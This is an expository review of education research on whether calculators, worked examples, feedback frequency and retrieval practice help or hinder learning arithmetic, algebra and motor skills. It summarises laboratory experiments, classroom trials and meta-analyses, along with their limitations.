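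The title of a 2011 paper by Aryn Pyke and Jo-Anne LeFevre begins *Calculator use need not undermine direct-access ability*. "Direct access" is their term for recalling an answer without working it out. A later study, *Expediting arithmetic automaticity* (Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre, 2018), best shows when this might hold. Participants learned new arithmetic problems and could answer from memory whenever they were able to. Otherwise, depending on the condition, they had to work out the answer in their heads, use a calculator, or use a calculator with scrambled keys.

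The scrambled calculator led to the best recall at the end. This fits the idea that learning depends on how often people try to remember, not on whether a calculator supplies the answer, since a scrambled calculator supplies answers just as reliably as a normal one. Hunting for keys is tedious, so people have a reason to check first whether they remember the answer, and each check is retrieval practice. The researchers considered whether people might instead be recalling answers while they calculated, but participants rarely broke off a calculation to give an answer from memory. The researchers recommend trying to recall the answer before doing anything else.

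The same calculator could therefore help or hinder, depending on what a student does in the two seconds before pressing a key. A designer could use this by making help slightly slow or awkward to get. The delay might only waste time on problems that the student can't answer from memory. Few students seem likely to choose a scrambled calculator or a slow chatbot if a normal one is available.

### Third-graders and their multiplication tables

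Undergraduates learning six invented facts are very different from children learning their multiplication tables. Danielle McNamara compared calculator use with calculation in a 1995 paper on how prior knowledge affects the benefit of working out answers. Pyke and colleagues cite it as evidence that people sometimes produce answers better later if they have calculated them. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz (2008) then made the comparison in third-grade classrooms. According to Vanderbilt University's summary of the study, *Calculator + math skills = A-OK*, some children spent a class period working out multiplication answers themselves while others read them off a calculator. All the children used a calculator to check their answers and then took a test.

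Children who knew few multiplication facts at the start did worse if they had read the answers from the calculator. For children who already knew some, it made no difference. The groups practised for the same amount of time, so the calculator users got through more problems, with fewer errors, but among the weaker children this extra practice didn't make up for not working out the answers. The benefit of working answers out may also have extended to problems the children had not practised. Pyke and colleagues found no such benefit, perhaps because undergraduates have little to learn about counting through the alphabet, while eight-year-olds still have a lot to learn about how to multiply.

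This seems to clash with expertise reversal, under which the stronger students should have lost the most. The type of help probably explains much of the difference, since a calculator shows the answer without the steps that a beginner needs. Children who knew more of the facts may also have recalled many answers before the calculator displayed them. That fits McNamara and Healy's finding that working out the answers helped only with problems people had not yet mastered.

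Another experiment from Vanderbilt seems at first to point the opposite way. *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning* (Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson, 2015) reports a study of 108 second and third graders who could not solve any of four problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The researchers taught half of the children a correct method and gave the others an unrelated task of the same length. All the children then worked on 12 problems, and half of each group were told after each one whether their answer was right. This feedback helped the children who had not been taught a method and hurt those who had. In a second experiment, with 101 children who had all been taught the method, feedback that included the correct answer also led to worse results than no feedback.

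Here the children who knew more lost out, whereas in the calculator study those who knew less did. But the calculator study varied whether children tried the problems before seeing the answers, which every child eventually saw. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson had every child try first and varied whether they found out how they had done. Children who know very little seem to need both to try a problem and to find out how they did. Children who have just learned a method may be better off practising it without feedback, which Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson suggest may make them more anxious about doing badly or take up their attention with information they already have.

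Their study randomly assigned which children would learn the method, so they can say that the knowledge itself changed the effect of feedback. In the calculator study, the children who knew few facts may have differed from their classmates in other ways too, such as how willing they were to try when they could get the answer by pressing a button.

### Feedback after every attempt

Researchers who study physical skills have looked at a similar problem. A golfer whose coach corrects every swing may come to need the coach. In 1984 Alan Salmoni and colleagues proposed the guidance hypothesis. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, summarise it as the prediction that feedback helps learners when they use it to reduce their errors and harms them when they rely on it.

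The best-known evidence comes from Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt (1990), whose participants practised moving a lever in a set pattern. Some saw their accuracy after every attempt. Others saw it after only half of their attempts, with feedback becoming less frequent as practice went on. The groups did about equally well in practice, but the group that had received less feedback was more accurate a day later on a test without feedback. Many textbooks turned this into a rule that frequent feedback improves performance during practice but damages learning.

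The rule now looks shaky. *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* reports that the studies behind it had far too few participants to reliably detect effects of a realistic size, and that there is no robust evidence either way. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* pooled 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Less frequent feedback was better by 0.21 SD on tests about a day later and by 0.06 SD on immediate tests. The larger benefit on later tests fits the guidance hypothesis, but the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Most of the 74 eligible articles did not report the data needed for the analysis, and the researchers could recover only some of it.

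The motor studies averaged about 31 participants. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 SD between two separate groups requires around 360 people in each. Some of the calculator and feedback experiments are about as small as the motor studies, so their results warrant similar caution. Pyke and colleagues' experiment is less vulnerable to the problems of small samples than most because each person served as their own comparison, and because the test scores, response times and reports of recall all support the same conclusion.

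Frequent feedback may also affect complex skills differently. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised on a ski simulator for two days. One group saw a measure of the timing of their movements on every attempt, another on half of their attempts, and a third never. On the third day, when nobody got feedback, the group that had always had it did best and the group that had never had it did worst. Someone learning to move a lever can soon feel whether they have got it right, but a beginner on a ski simulator may have no idea what to change. The study is too small to settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that findings from six alphabet sums will hold for essays or calculus.

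### A few hundred sums and a school education

Laboratory experiments can fix the amount of practice, which schools cannot do. Pyke and colleagues point out that researchers in earlier calculator studies often could not control how much participants had practised beforehand, or ensure that people with and without calculators practised equally. When a class uses calculators for a year, the pupils also do more problems, or harder ones, or spend the time on something else, and the teacher may change the lessons to suit. Here, everybody had 36 rounds, the order of conditions was balanced and the same facts appeared on the screen, so there is little doubt about what caused the difference in recall.

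This control limits the experiments to what people can learn in an hour or two. Pyke's participants answered 216 items with each method, whereas Skinner estimated that a program for four grades of spelling would need 20,000 to 25,000. Most of the tests came minutes after practice, too early to show the full benefits of retrieval practice, so the harm from using a calculator might be larger after a month. It might also be smaller, because a child who forgets 7 × 8 will see it again in later lessons, but participants don't see problems like G + 4 again after the experiment.

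Most of these experiments also tested the same thing that the tool supplied. A pupil who uses a calculator while learning to set up equations might forget some multiplication facts but learn enough extra algebra to make up for it. An experiment that covers only multiplication facts can measure the forgetting but not the gain in algebra. Pyke and colleagues raise the possibility that a calculator could instead make a longer problem harder to follow, because the pupil has to stop to find and operate it for every small sum. They did not test this, and they could not say how many more rounds with the calculator people would have needed before they remembered the answers.

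## Experiments on studying worked solutions

A calculator that shows K after G + 4 doesn't show how to get there. Researchers have found more encouraging results with worked examples, which show students the whole method. *Learning from Examples*, a review of this research by Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), includes an example that asks for the chance of drawing a red ball and then a white one, without replacement, from a box of three red and two white. The solution finds the chance of red on the first draw (3/5) and white on the second (2/4), then multiplies them to get 3/10.

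When the research began, most educators recommended practice. In 1959, one professor of mathematics education said the best way to teach problem solving was to give children "lots of problems to solve".

### Algebra with half the problems already solved

In 1985 Sweller and Cooper published five experiments on algebra. The first compared students in Year 9, students in Year 11 and university mathematics students. The more experienced students remembered equations better, and were better at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different methods. Sweller and Cooper thought that skill in algebra depends on knowing many familiar patterns, or schemas, and that searching for solutions is a slow way to learn them.

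The other four experiments tested whether studying solutions would be faster. One group solved every problem, as in ordinary homework. The other group got pairs of problems of the same type, with the first already solved, and had to solve the second. To give an invented example, a student might read the solution to 5x − 4 = 2x + 11 and then solve 7x − 3 = 4x + 9.

Students took much less time to study a solution than to solve a problem, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. The fifth experiment gave both groups the same study time. According to Matuschak's summary of the paper, *Sweller, J., & Cooper, G. A. (1985). The Use of Worked Examples*, the students who had studied solutions took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

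Students who studied worked solutions gained nothing on problems with a different structure, even when the change was modest. Someone who had studied the pair above might do no better on 3(x − 2) = 12 than someone who had not. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners learn particular types of problem, and that they probably grasp general rules only after a lot of practice with many types. The benefit was large, but it would help a student whose exam repeats the homework with new numbers much more than one whose exam does not.

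Studying worked solutions may help more when the examples vary. Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment by Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer in which students at a technical school either studied solutions to six geometry problems or solved the problems themselves. The problems were either all of one type or of two types. On a test that required students to combine what they had learned in new ways, those who had studied solutions did better, and they gained more from the variety than those who had solved the problems.

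The benefit of studying worked solutions also depends on their layout. When Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller gave students geometry solutions with the diagram in one place and the explanation in another, the students learned no more than those who solved the problems, and were slower on the test. Solutions with the explanation written into the diagram worked better than solving problems.

### Compared with what?

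The most recent meta-analysis of these experiments in mathematics is *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, by Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023). They pooled 55 studies, from primary school to university, and found an average benefit of 0.48 SD. Correct examples worked better than incorrect ones or a mixture of the two.

That is a large effect by Kraft's standards, but it depends on what the comparison groups were doing. Corral, Carpenter and St. Hilaire (2023), in *The effects of retrieval versus study on analogical problem solving*, point out that many experiments gave no feedback to the students who solved problems. A student using a wrong method could repeat it throughout practice without learning that it was wrong.

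They made a fairer comparison using four puzzles with different stories but the same solution. In one, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays that would burn healthy tissue at full strength, and the solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In another, a general has to send an army to a fortress in small groups because a large force would set off mines on any road. All the students first read one puzzle with its solution. Half then read two more solved puzzles, while the others typed their own solution to each before seeing the correct one.

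A week later, 106 students tried the remaining puzzle, and the two groups did equally well. Three more experiments, which tested students right after practice, also found no difference. In one of them, students who solved the puzzles without feedback did worse than the others, which supports the objection to the older studies. In another, students who had typed their own solutions were better at solving the same puzzles again but no better at solving a new one.

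Because both groups saw the same solutions, these experiments come close to isolating the effect of trying first. Trying first neither helped nor hurt performance on a new puzzle. But everyone who tried first had some preparation, and one puzzle per person is a crude test.

Reading was quicker, taking about 7 minutes rather than 9 in the first experiment. Other researchers have also found equal learning in less time. McLaren and colleagues found that students learned equally well from four kinds of material but needed much less time with worked examples. A follow-up, *Worked examples are more efficient for learning than high-assistance instructional software*, reduced the feedback in case it had hidden a difference in learning, and found the same pattern.

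### Explaining the steps

Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) investigated why some students learn more than others from the same solutions. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Chi's team asked college students who knew no physics to talk aloud while studying worked examples. When an example did not justify a step, the students who later solved more problems tended to stop and work out a reason themselves, which Chi called self-explanation. These students also judged their understanding more accurately and looked back at the examples less often when solving problems.

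The study can't show that explaining caused the better results, since more able students may both explain more and solve more. But experiments that taught students to explain also suggest that explaining helps. Alexander Renkl and colleagues gave half their participants about 15 minutes of training in self-explanation before they studied solutions to interest-rate problems. The trained students explained more, by about 2 SD, and did better on transfer problems.

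Most students explain little of a worked solution to themselves unless prompted. Renkl found that only a minority of college students studied the examples successfully, either by predicting the next step before reading it or by relating each step to a principle. The rest spent very little time on the examples. Robin Stark left blanks in Renkl's examples for students to fill in and gave them feedback on what they wrote. Students who filled in the blanks reread and paraphrased less, explained more, and were better at applying the method to new problems. Asking students to prepare to teach a partner did not help, partly because it made them anxious.

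Some worked solutions may also leave students little to explain. In an experiment by Mitchell Nathan and colleagues, training in self-explanation helped students with algebra word problems but not with rearranging equations. To explain why 4.85 + 2.35x represents a taxi fare, a student has to think about how fares work. There is less to explain about "subtract 2x from both sides", at least for a student who accepts the rule.

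Explaining also takes time that students could spend on something else. In *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson tested whether it is worth that time with 69 children in grades 2 to 4. The researchers taught all of them a method for problems such as 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8. One group then solved six problems. Another solved the same six and, after each one, explained how imaginary pupils had reached a right and a wrong answer and why each was right or wrong. A third group solved twelve problems without explaining anything.

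| Group | Children | Average minutes of practice | Score on methods after two weeks, out of 8 | Score on concepts after two weeks, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six problems | 17 | 6.3 | 3.12 | 6.35 |
| Six problems with explaining | 21 | 14.3 | 4.86 | 7.81 |
| Twelve problems | 31 | 12.0 | 4.26 | 7.84 |

The children who explained understood the concepts better than those who solved only six problems. They had no reliable advantage over those who solved twelve, although they may have done slightly better on problems with an unfamiliar layout. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Most of the children's explanations simply described the procedure, and only 6 per cent mentioned that the two sides had to be equal.

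Similarly, Barbieri and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that worked examples had smaller effects in studies that added prompts for self-explanation than in those that didn't. The studies probably differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that prompts do harm. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that a tool could ensure learning by adding "Can you explain this step?" under each line.

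### A week later

In van Gog and Kester's *A test of the testing effect* (2012), forty students learned electrical fault-finding by either studying four worked examples or alternating between studying an example and solving a similar problem. The two groups did equally well after five minutes, but a week later those who had only studied examples did better. Research on retrieval practice suggests the opposite, that students who only read solutions will fall behind over time because they never have to recall the method. Chen and colleagues cite van Gog and Kester's result in support of cognitive load theory.

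Later experiments did not reproduce that advantage. In the original experiment, all 40 students took one test five minutes after practice and another a week later, so the first might have affected their results on the second. In *Testing After Worked Example Study Does Not Enhance Delayed Problem-Solving Performance*, van Gog, Kester and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 120 students and gave each student only one of the two tests. After a week, those who had only studied examples scored 50 per cent and those who had alternated examples with problems scored 51 per cent. In three further experiments, solving problems was again no better than continuing to study.

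One possible explanation is that students have to know a method before they can practise recalling it. Students in the first of these experiments scored only 35 per cent on their first practice problem. But van Gog and colleagues also gave everyone four examples before asking half the students to solve problems, and still found no benefit a week later.

John Sweller and Tamara van Gog have argued that retrieval practice becomes less useful as material becomes more complex. *Learning depends on knowledge* (Carvalho, Rachatasumrit and Koedinger, 2022) summarises replies by Jeffrey Karpicke, William Aue and Katherine Rawson, who point out that retrieval practice improves learning from complex texts and that complexity is hard to define. Karpicke also blames the design of the worked-example experiments for their failure to find a benefit from retrieval practice, as Matuschak notes in *Worked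 example effect*.

Carvalho and colleagues think it matters whether people are learning facts or skills. People learning a formula for the area of a shape have to remember it exactly, whereas those learning to calculate areas also have to notice which features of a problem matter. In their experiment, people learning facts did better with more practice, while those learning skills did better when extra examples replaced some of the practice. The test came only minutes later, so the experiment doesn't show whether these differences would last a week.

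What students retrieve also matters. *Improving Problem Solving with Retrieval-Based Learning*, a dissertation on teaching a topic in probability, reports that students who repeatedly recalled the steps of a procedure remembered them better than students who reread them, but were no better at solving problems. Darren Yeo and Lisa Fazio (2019) instead compared solving problems with studying solutions. According to Matuschak, in *Yeo, D. J., & Fazio, L. K. (2019). The optimal learning strategy*, studying solutions was better for solving new problems after a short delay, and practice was better after a longer one, but only if students had practised on problems in an identical format.

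*After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term performance than example study* (2025) reports the clearest result in favour of practice. In the experiment, 166 Dutch fifth-graders studied worked examples or solved problems, and each took a test either five minutes or a week later. There was no significant difference after five minutes, but after a week the children who had solved problems did better on both simple and complex tasks.

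The comparison began after the children had learned the basics. That may help to explain why the results differed from those of the experiments on electrical faults, although the students' ages and the subject also differed. Even if neither method is better for a beginner's memory, solving a problem can help students judge how much they have learned. *Effects of problem solving after worked example study* (Baars, van Gog and colleagues, 2014) found that primary school children overestimated their learning less if they solved a problem after studying an example, but they were no better at deciding which examples to study again.

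### Trying before being taught

Manu Kapur's work on productive failure seems to contradict the case for starting with a solution. Students in his studies might have to invent a measure of a football player's consistency before they learn about standard deviation. They usually fail to find the standard method but come up with several partial ones, such as comparing highest and lowest scores. The teacher then compares these with the standard method and explains its advantages.

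In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies that compared solving problems before being taught with solving them afterwards. Students who tried the problems first did better by 0.36 SD on average, but teaching first worked better for children in grades 2 to 5 and for general skills not tied to one subject.

Van Gog and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which students did better if they studied a worked example before solving a similar problem than if they solved the problem first. In a small 2019 meta-analysis, Milou van Harsel and colleagues estimated the advantage of starting with the example at 0.35 SD, with large differences between studies.

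The two meta-analyses found effects of almost the same size in opposite directions, but they looked at different kinds of attempts. Kapur chooses problems that students can approach with what they already know, such as averages, and the later lesson uses their attempts. In the experiments on worked examples, a beginner may have no idea how to diagnose a faulty circuit, and the solution they then read is the same whatever they wrote. A student who tries an equation, gives up and asks an app for the solution is closer to the beginner with the circuit, unless the app responds to what they tried.

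### Taking the steps away

If solutions help beginners and practice helps more experienced students, a lesson should move from studying solutions to solving problems. Atkinson and colleagues relate this to John Anderson's account of how people acquire a skill. In that account, people first solve problems by analogy with examples, then by following rules they can put into words. They become quick and accurate only after long practice, and at that stage solving problems is what matters.

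Slava Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) taught apprentices in mechanical trades to write programs for industrial controllers. Apprentices who studied worked examples did better at first, but they lost their lead as they gained experience, and eventually solving problems became the better way to learn. Because the change happened during training, this is stronger evidence for expertise reversal than a comparison of good and weak students, who may differ in many ways besides what they know. Barbieri and colleagues, however, found that examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

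Renkl and Atkinson proposed making the change gradually, by removing one step at a time. They call this fading. For the equation 5x − 4 = 2x + 11, it might look like this:

| Step | Full example | Last step removed | Last two steps removed | Open problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2x from both sides | 3x − 4 = 11 | 3x − 4 = 11 | 3x − 4 = 11 | ? |
| Add 4 to both sides | 3x = 15 | 3x = 15 | ? | ? |
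| Divide both sides by 3 | x = 5 | ? | ? | ? |

In the first column the student only has to understand the solution. In the second they have to divide 15 by 3, which they can probably do already, and in the third they also have to see that adding 4 will leave 3x by itself. The open problem would hide the left-hand column too, so the student would also have to decide what to do. A teacher would use a new equation at each stage so that the student can't fill the gaps from memory.

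In experiments published in 2002, Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues tested faded examples, which leave out more steps each time for students to fill in. Students who used them did better on similar test problems than those who alternated between complete examples and problems. Removing the last step first worked better than removing the first step first. In 2003, Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill added questions asking which principle lay behind each step. The questions improved transfer without taking more time, so prompts can help when they direct students to something specific.

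The benefit of fading is smaller when students already have good help. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues added faded examples to a tutoring program that already guided students through problems. In the first of two experiments, students who used this version learned about as much as those who used the ordinary one, but in less time.

Alternating examples with problems also works better than giving all the examples first. Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment in which students learning a programming language either studied six examples before solving six problems or solved a matching problem after each example. Those who alternated were faster and more accurate on new problems.

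In nearly all of these experiments, the solved problem differed from the one students had to solve, so they could not simply copy the solution. Van Gog and colleagues also kept students from looking back at an example while solving a problem. An app that solves equations from a photograph shows the solution to the assigned problem, and the student can copy it line by line without reading it. To get the benefits found in the experiments, a beginner could ask the app to solve a similar equation, study the steps, close the app and then do the homework. After a few equations, they would do better to work without the app.

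## Classroom studies of calculators

Students use calculators in school alongside a teacher, a textbook and a good deal of pencil-and-paper work, so the effect of calculators is harder to isolate there than in Pyke and colleagues' alphabet arithmetic. But it is the effect schools care about, and researchers have studied it since about 1970. In 1974 a basic four-function calculator still cost nearly 50 dollars, and very few classrooms had one. By 2000 there were more than 120 studies of how calculators affect students, according to Ellington's *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000).

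### The typical study

Most researchers let one or more whole classes use calculators in mathematics lessons while other classes covered the same material without them, and then tested everyone. *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities*, a study from Virginia Tech, included 175 students in six sixth-grade classes at two schools. In each school, two classes learned about decimals and metric units with calculators and one with only pencil and paper, for 30 to 50 minutes a day. The researcher drew lots to decide which classes got the calculators.

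Randomly assigning six classes to methods provides much weaker evidence than randomly assigning 175 students. Classmates share a teacher, so their scores tend to be alike, and one good teacher can make a method look effective. If a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes, which is plausible, 175 students in six classes provide about as much information as 26 students assigned individually. Many calculator studies did not use random assignment. Ellington describes the studies she reviewed as quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers used existing classes.

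Students in the comparison classes sometimes used calculators too. In *The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement*, another study of sixth-graders, ten students in the pencil-and-paper group admitted using calculators at home. Excluding them did not change the results, which favoured calculators. But within a few years of 1974 nearly every American home had a calculator, so later studies mostly compared students who used one in class with students who could use one after school.

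### Calculators on the test

Researchers also had to decide whether students could use their calculators on the test. Ray Hembree, who did the first large statistical review of the subject, called results from tests with calculators "extension" effects and results from tests without them "maintenance" effects. Salomon and colleagues later drew a similar distinction between effects with a technology and effects of it.

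Comparisons between students who learned with and without calculators can be unfair whether or not the test allows calculators. Loveless (2004), in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*, points out that banning calculators from the test may put students who learned with them at a disadvantage. Allowing them may make students look better at arithmetic when they are only better at using calculators.

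The measured benefit depends heavily on whether students can use calculators on the test. Loveless counts 13 studies of computation that allowed them, with an average benefit of 0.43 SD. In the 15 studies that didn't, the average was 0.03 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Weighting all 28 studies equally would give an average of about 0.2 SD, nearly all of it from the studies that allowed calculators on the test.

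Seven of the 53 studies that Ellington pooled involved no lessons with calculators, only an exam, so they can show how using a calculator affects the score on that exam but not how it affects learning.

### Four reviews

*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (Roberts, 1980) reviewed 34 studies, from elementary school to college. Calculators seemed to improve computation, especially when students could also use them on the test, but there was little evidence that they helped students understand concepts. Ellington adds that half of the elementary-school studies in the review found better computation, even though none of them allowed calculators on the final test.

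Early reviewers often counted how many studies had found a significant difference, which works badly when the studies are small. If calculators really improved scores by 0.2 SD and every study had 50 students in each group, only about one study in six would find a significant difference. In a review of 34 such studies, on average about 28 would find no significant difference, and the reviewer might conclude that calculators do nothing.

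Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, converted the results of calculator studies to effect sizes and averaged them. He used 529 effects from 79 reports, mostly on students in grades 3 to 9, and published the findings in 1986 with his supervisor, Donald Dessart. Average students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching got better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic and problem solving. Students of low and high ability showed no gain or loss on tests without calculators.

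The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage the basic skills of average students. Hembree and Dessart took this as a sign that calculators "may not be appropriate for use at all times".

The result could be chance, since splitting the data by grade and ability will probably produce a bad result somewhere. But it's also the sort of harm one would expect in the years when children are learning to multiply and divide. Later reviewers did not find it again, but they had few studies of young children.

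Brian Smith's 1997 review covered 24 studies from 1984 to 1995. As Ellington summarises it, students who used calculators became better at computation and problem solving, and their pencil-and-paper skills did not suffer. Smith found no significant effect on achievement in grades 4 to 6. He also found that calculators improved understanding of concepts, which Hembree had not, but this finding was based on nine effects, compared with Hembree's 39. Ellington criticises Smith for missing several important studies from the period.

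Ellington's dissertation covered 53 studies from 1983 to June 2000, and she published an updated version as a journal article in 2003. The studies she covered overlap with Smith's, so their results aren't independent. Hembree's collection ended in 1982, so it is almost entirely independent of hers.

### What students could do without the calculator

Ellington reported separate results for tests with and without calculators. In the table, "operational skills" are those needed to carry out a given task, including computation and concepts. "Problem solving" requires the student to work out which skills to use. The 95 per cent interval is roughly the range of true averages that fit the data.

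| Tested without calculators | Students | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational skills | Low ability, all grades | +0.30 | +0.11 to +0.49 |
| Operational skills | Mixed ability, kindergarten to grade 5 | +0.07 | −0.02 to +0.16 |
| Operational skills | Mixed ability, grades 6 to 8 | +0.39 | Results too varied |
| Operational skills | Mixed ability, grades 9 to 12 | +0.08 | +0.04 to +0.12 |
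| Operational skills | High ability, all grades | −0.23 | −0.48 to +0.01 |
| Computation only | Low ability | +0.30 | +0.08 to +0.52 |
| Computation only | Mixed ability | +0.08 | −0.01 to +0.18 |
| Computation only | High ability | −0.31 | Results too varied |
| Problem solving | All | +0.12 | +0.01 to +0.22 |

For most students, the effects of using calculators in class are close to zero or slightly positive. When students could use calculators on the test, the average effects on operational skills were much larger, at 0.38 SD up to grade 8 and 0.28 SD in grades 9 to 12.

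The benefit for weaker students is surprising given the Vanderbilt experiment, in which children who knew few multiplication facts learned less when they read answers off a calculator. Age may explain some of the difference. Nearly 70 per cent of Ellington's studies included at least one of grades 8 to 12, and a fifteen-year-old who is slow at arithmetic may get through more algebra with a calculator. But age doesn't easily explain why the weaker students also got better at arithmetic.

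Calculators may have held back strong students' pencil-and-paper skills. Ellington acknowledges this possibility in the body of the dissertation, but in the abstract describes their operational skills as "neither helped nor hindered". The evidence is thin in either case. The −0.23 SD figure is based on five results, after Ellington removed a sixth, of +1.23 SD, as an outlier. The ten results behind the −0.31 SD for computation ranged from −1.33 to +0.54.

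Graphing calculators produced the only statistically significant harm. Students who had used them scored 0.27 SD lower on computation without a calculator. That average came from only four results, and Ellington calculated that two more studies with no effect would make it non-significant. Still, it is hard to reconcile with her conclusion that students keep their pencil-and-paper skills whatever type of calculator they use.

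There are also reasons to be cautious about the gains. The gain in problem solving, +0.12 SD, is only just significant. The gain in weaker students' operational skills would lose its significance if three more studies found no effect. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, since almost every study supplied several effects (one supplied 18) and students in the same class are not independent of one another. On the other hand, 34 of the 53 studies were doctoral dissertations. Students usually submit their dissertations whatever they find, so this collection is less likely than a set of journal articles to leave out disappointing results.

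Calculators might also help by making students like mathematics more, and Hembree found that they did. Ellington's average effects on attitudes across all types of calculator were 0.05 SD up to grade 8 and 0.11 SD in high school, neither significant. Only graphing calculators had a clear effect, of 0.38 SD.

### Weeks later

All the results in the table come from tests given straight after the teaching. Only three of Ellington's 53 studies tested students again after a planned delay of two to twelve weeks.

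These studies produced four estimates for operational skills tested without calculators: −0.23, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.10 SD. The average is −0.14 SD (interval −0.39 to +0.11). Ellington concludes that the groups did not differ, but the data are also compatible with a loss of more than a third of a standard deviation. All four estimates are negative, but they come from at most three studies, so they are weaker evidence of harm than four separate studies would be.

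Ellington found no estimates of how well students retained problem-solving skills when tested without calculators, and none of transfer on such tests. The only three estimates of transfer came from students who had calculators during the test, and Ellington did not average them.

Few later summaries mention this gap, but it matters because, in the laboratory, the benefits of practising recall often appear only after days or weeks. If calculators reduce that practice, a test on the last day of the unit could miss most of the harm. However, students do a lot of arithmetic in later lessons, which might undo that harm.

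### How far the trials go

The calculator classes in these trials were usually still learning pencil-and-paper methods. Hembree describes calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction", and the evidence is mostly limited to that kind of use. Students who use calculators for some exercises and work others by hand are still practising arithmetic, whereas Pyke's participants had to use a calculator for every sum.

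The trials were also fairly short. Roughly 40 per cent of those in Ellington's collection lasted 30 days or less, though the longest lasted 650 school days, or about three and a half years. One study included kindergarten, one included first grade, and none included second grade. For these grades, Ellington recommends using calculators only for experimentation and recreation.

Some researchers have tried lessons designed around calculators. Across seven results for problem solving, with calculators allowed on the test, the average effect was 0.71 SD. It's impossible to tell whether the calculators or the lessons made the difference, because the comparison classes had neither.

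The National Mathematics Advisory Panel, which the US president set up to advise on teaching, was more selective than the earlier reviewers. Its 2008 report accepted only 11 calculator studies as rigorous enough, all but one of them more than 20 years old. These showed little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over up to a year. The panel still warned that calculators would harm fluency if they kept children from learning to calculate automatically, and asked for better research on long-term effects. Algebra teachers it surveyed were concerned about how much students had relied on calculators in earlier grades.

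Ten years later, English reviewers were more positive. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on teaching mathematics to children aged 9 to 14 for the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in schools. Their review, *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, drew on 66 meta-analyses covering all aspects of the subject. In *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, the charity concludes that calculators can improve both calculation and problem solving if teachers use them thoughtfully. It recommends that primary pupils use them regularly but not every day, and that older pupils have them more often so that they learn when not to use one.

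The English reviewers relied on existing meta-analyses, so their support for calculators doesn't add a new set of trials to Hembree's and Ellington's. Their advice on teaching is more specific than the evidence behind it. For instance, the Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* suggests that pupils could learn to estimate a difficult answer before working it out on the calculator. This would make them attempt something first, which the laboratory experiments suggest is important, but the classroom trials rarely compared different ways of using a calculator.

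In 2025 Nicole McNeil and colleagues reviewed research on arithmetic fluency, the ability to calculate quickly and accurately, which leaves attention free for harder work. They recommend teaching strategies explicitly and then giving children well-organised practice in recalling facts, with time limits only once the children are accurate. Replacing this practice with a calculator would go against their advice, but using one to check answers, or to do the arithmetic in a lesson about something else, would not necessarily do so.

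Together, the trials suggest that adding calculators to ordinary teaching did little measurable harm over weeks or months to what most students could do without them, and may have helped some. They don't show what would happen if calculators replaced most written arithmetic from the first years of school.

### Nine-year-olds on a national test

Loveless used questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test that the US government gives to samples of students across the country. Its long-term version has kept much the same questions since 1973. On ten of the arithmetic questions for nine-year-olds, a randomly chosen group of children could use a calculator and the others could not. The percentages below are the average shares of correct answers in 1999.

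| Operation | Calculator available | No calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 87.0% | 78.4% |
| Subtraction | 89.2% | 59.7% |
| Multiplication | 87.9% | 42.5% |
| Division | 77.1% | 48.3% |
| All ten questions | 85.3% | 57.2% |

Nobody recorded whether the children actually used the calculators. Even so, the difference is large, and an official who saw only the first column would conclude that nine-year-olds had nearly mastered arithmetic. Loveless compares this to concluding that a child can ride a bike because they can ride one with training wheels.

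The apparent trend also depended on whether children could use calculators. Between 1990 and 1999, the average score on the ten questions rose by 2.4 percentage points with calculators and fell by 1.9 without them. The gap between Black and white children narrowed by 4.1 points with calculators and widened by 3.1 without them. At the time, the main version of the national test allowed calculators on 35 to 40 per cent of fourth-grade questions and did not report a separate score for computation. Most states also allowed calculators on at least part of their own tests.

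This is strong evidence that tests taken with calculators can't show whether children can calculate. It is much weaker evidence about how calculators affect learning, because the study randomized only who had a calculator during the test. The children without calculators might have been just as weak at multiplication if they had never used one in class.

Loveless suspects that calculators contributed to the declines of the 1990s, when their use in classrooms grew. The steepest decline was in seventeen-year-olds' scores on fractions, which fell from 75.8 to 55.5 per cent correct. But textbooks were also giving less space to computation and more to geometry, data and problem solving, and Loveless accepts that no one can be certain of the cause. Seventeen-year-olds also got better at percentages over the decade, which we might not expect if calculators had weakened arithmetic in general. Neither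 trend is very reliable, because there were only three questions on fractions and six on percentages.

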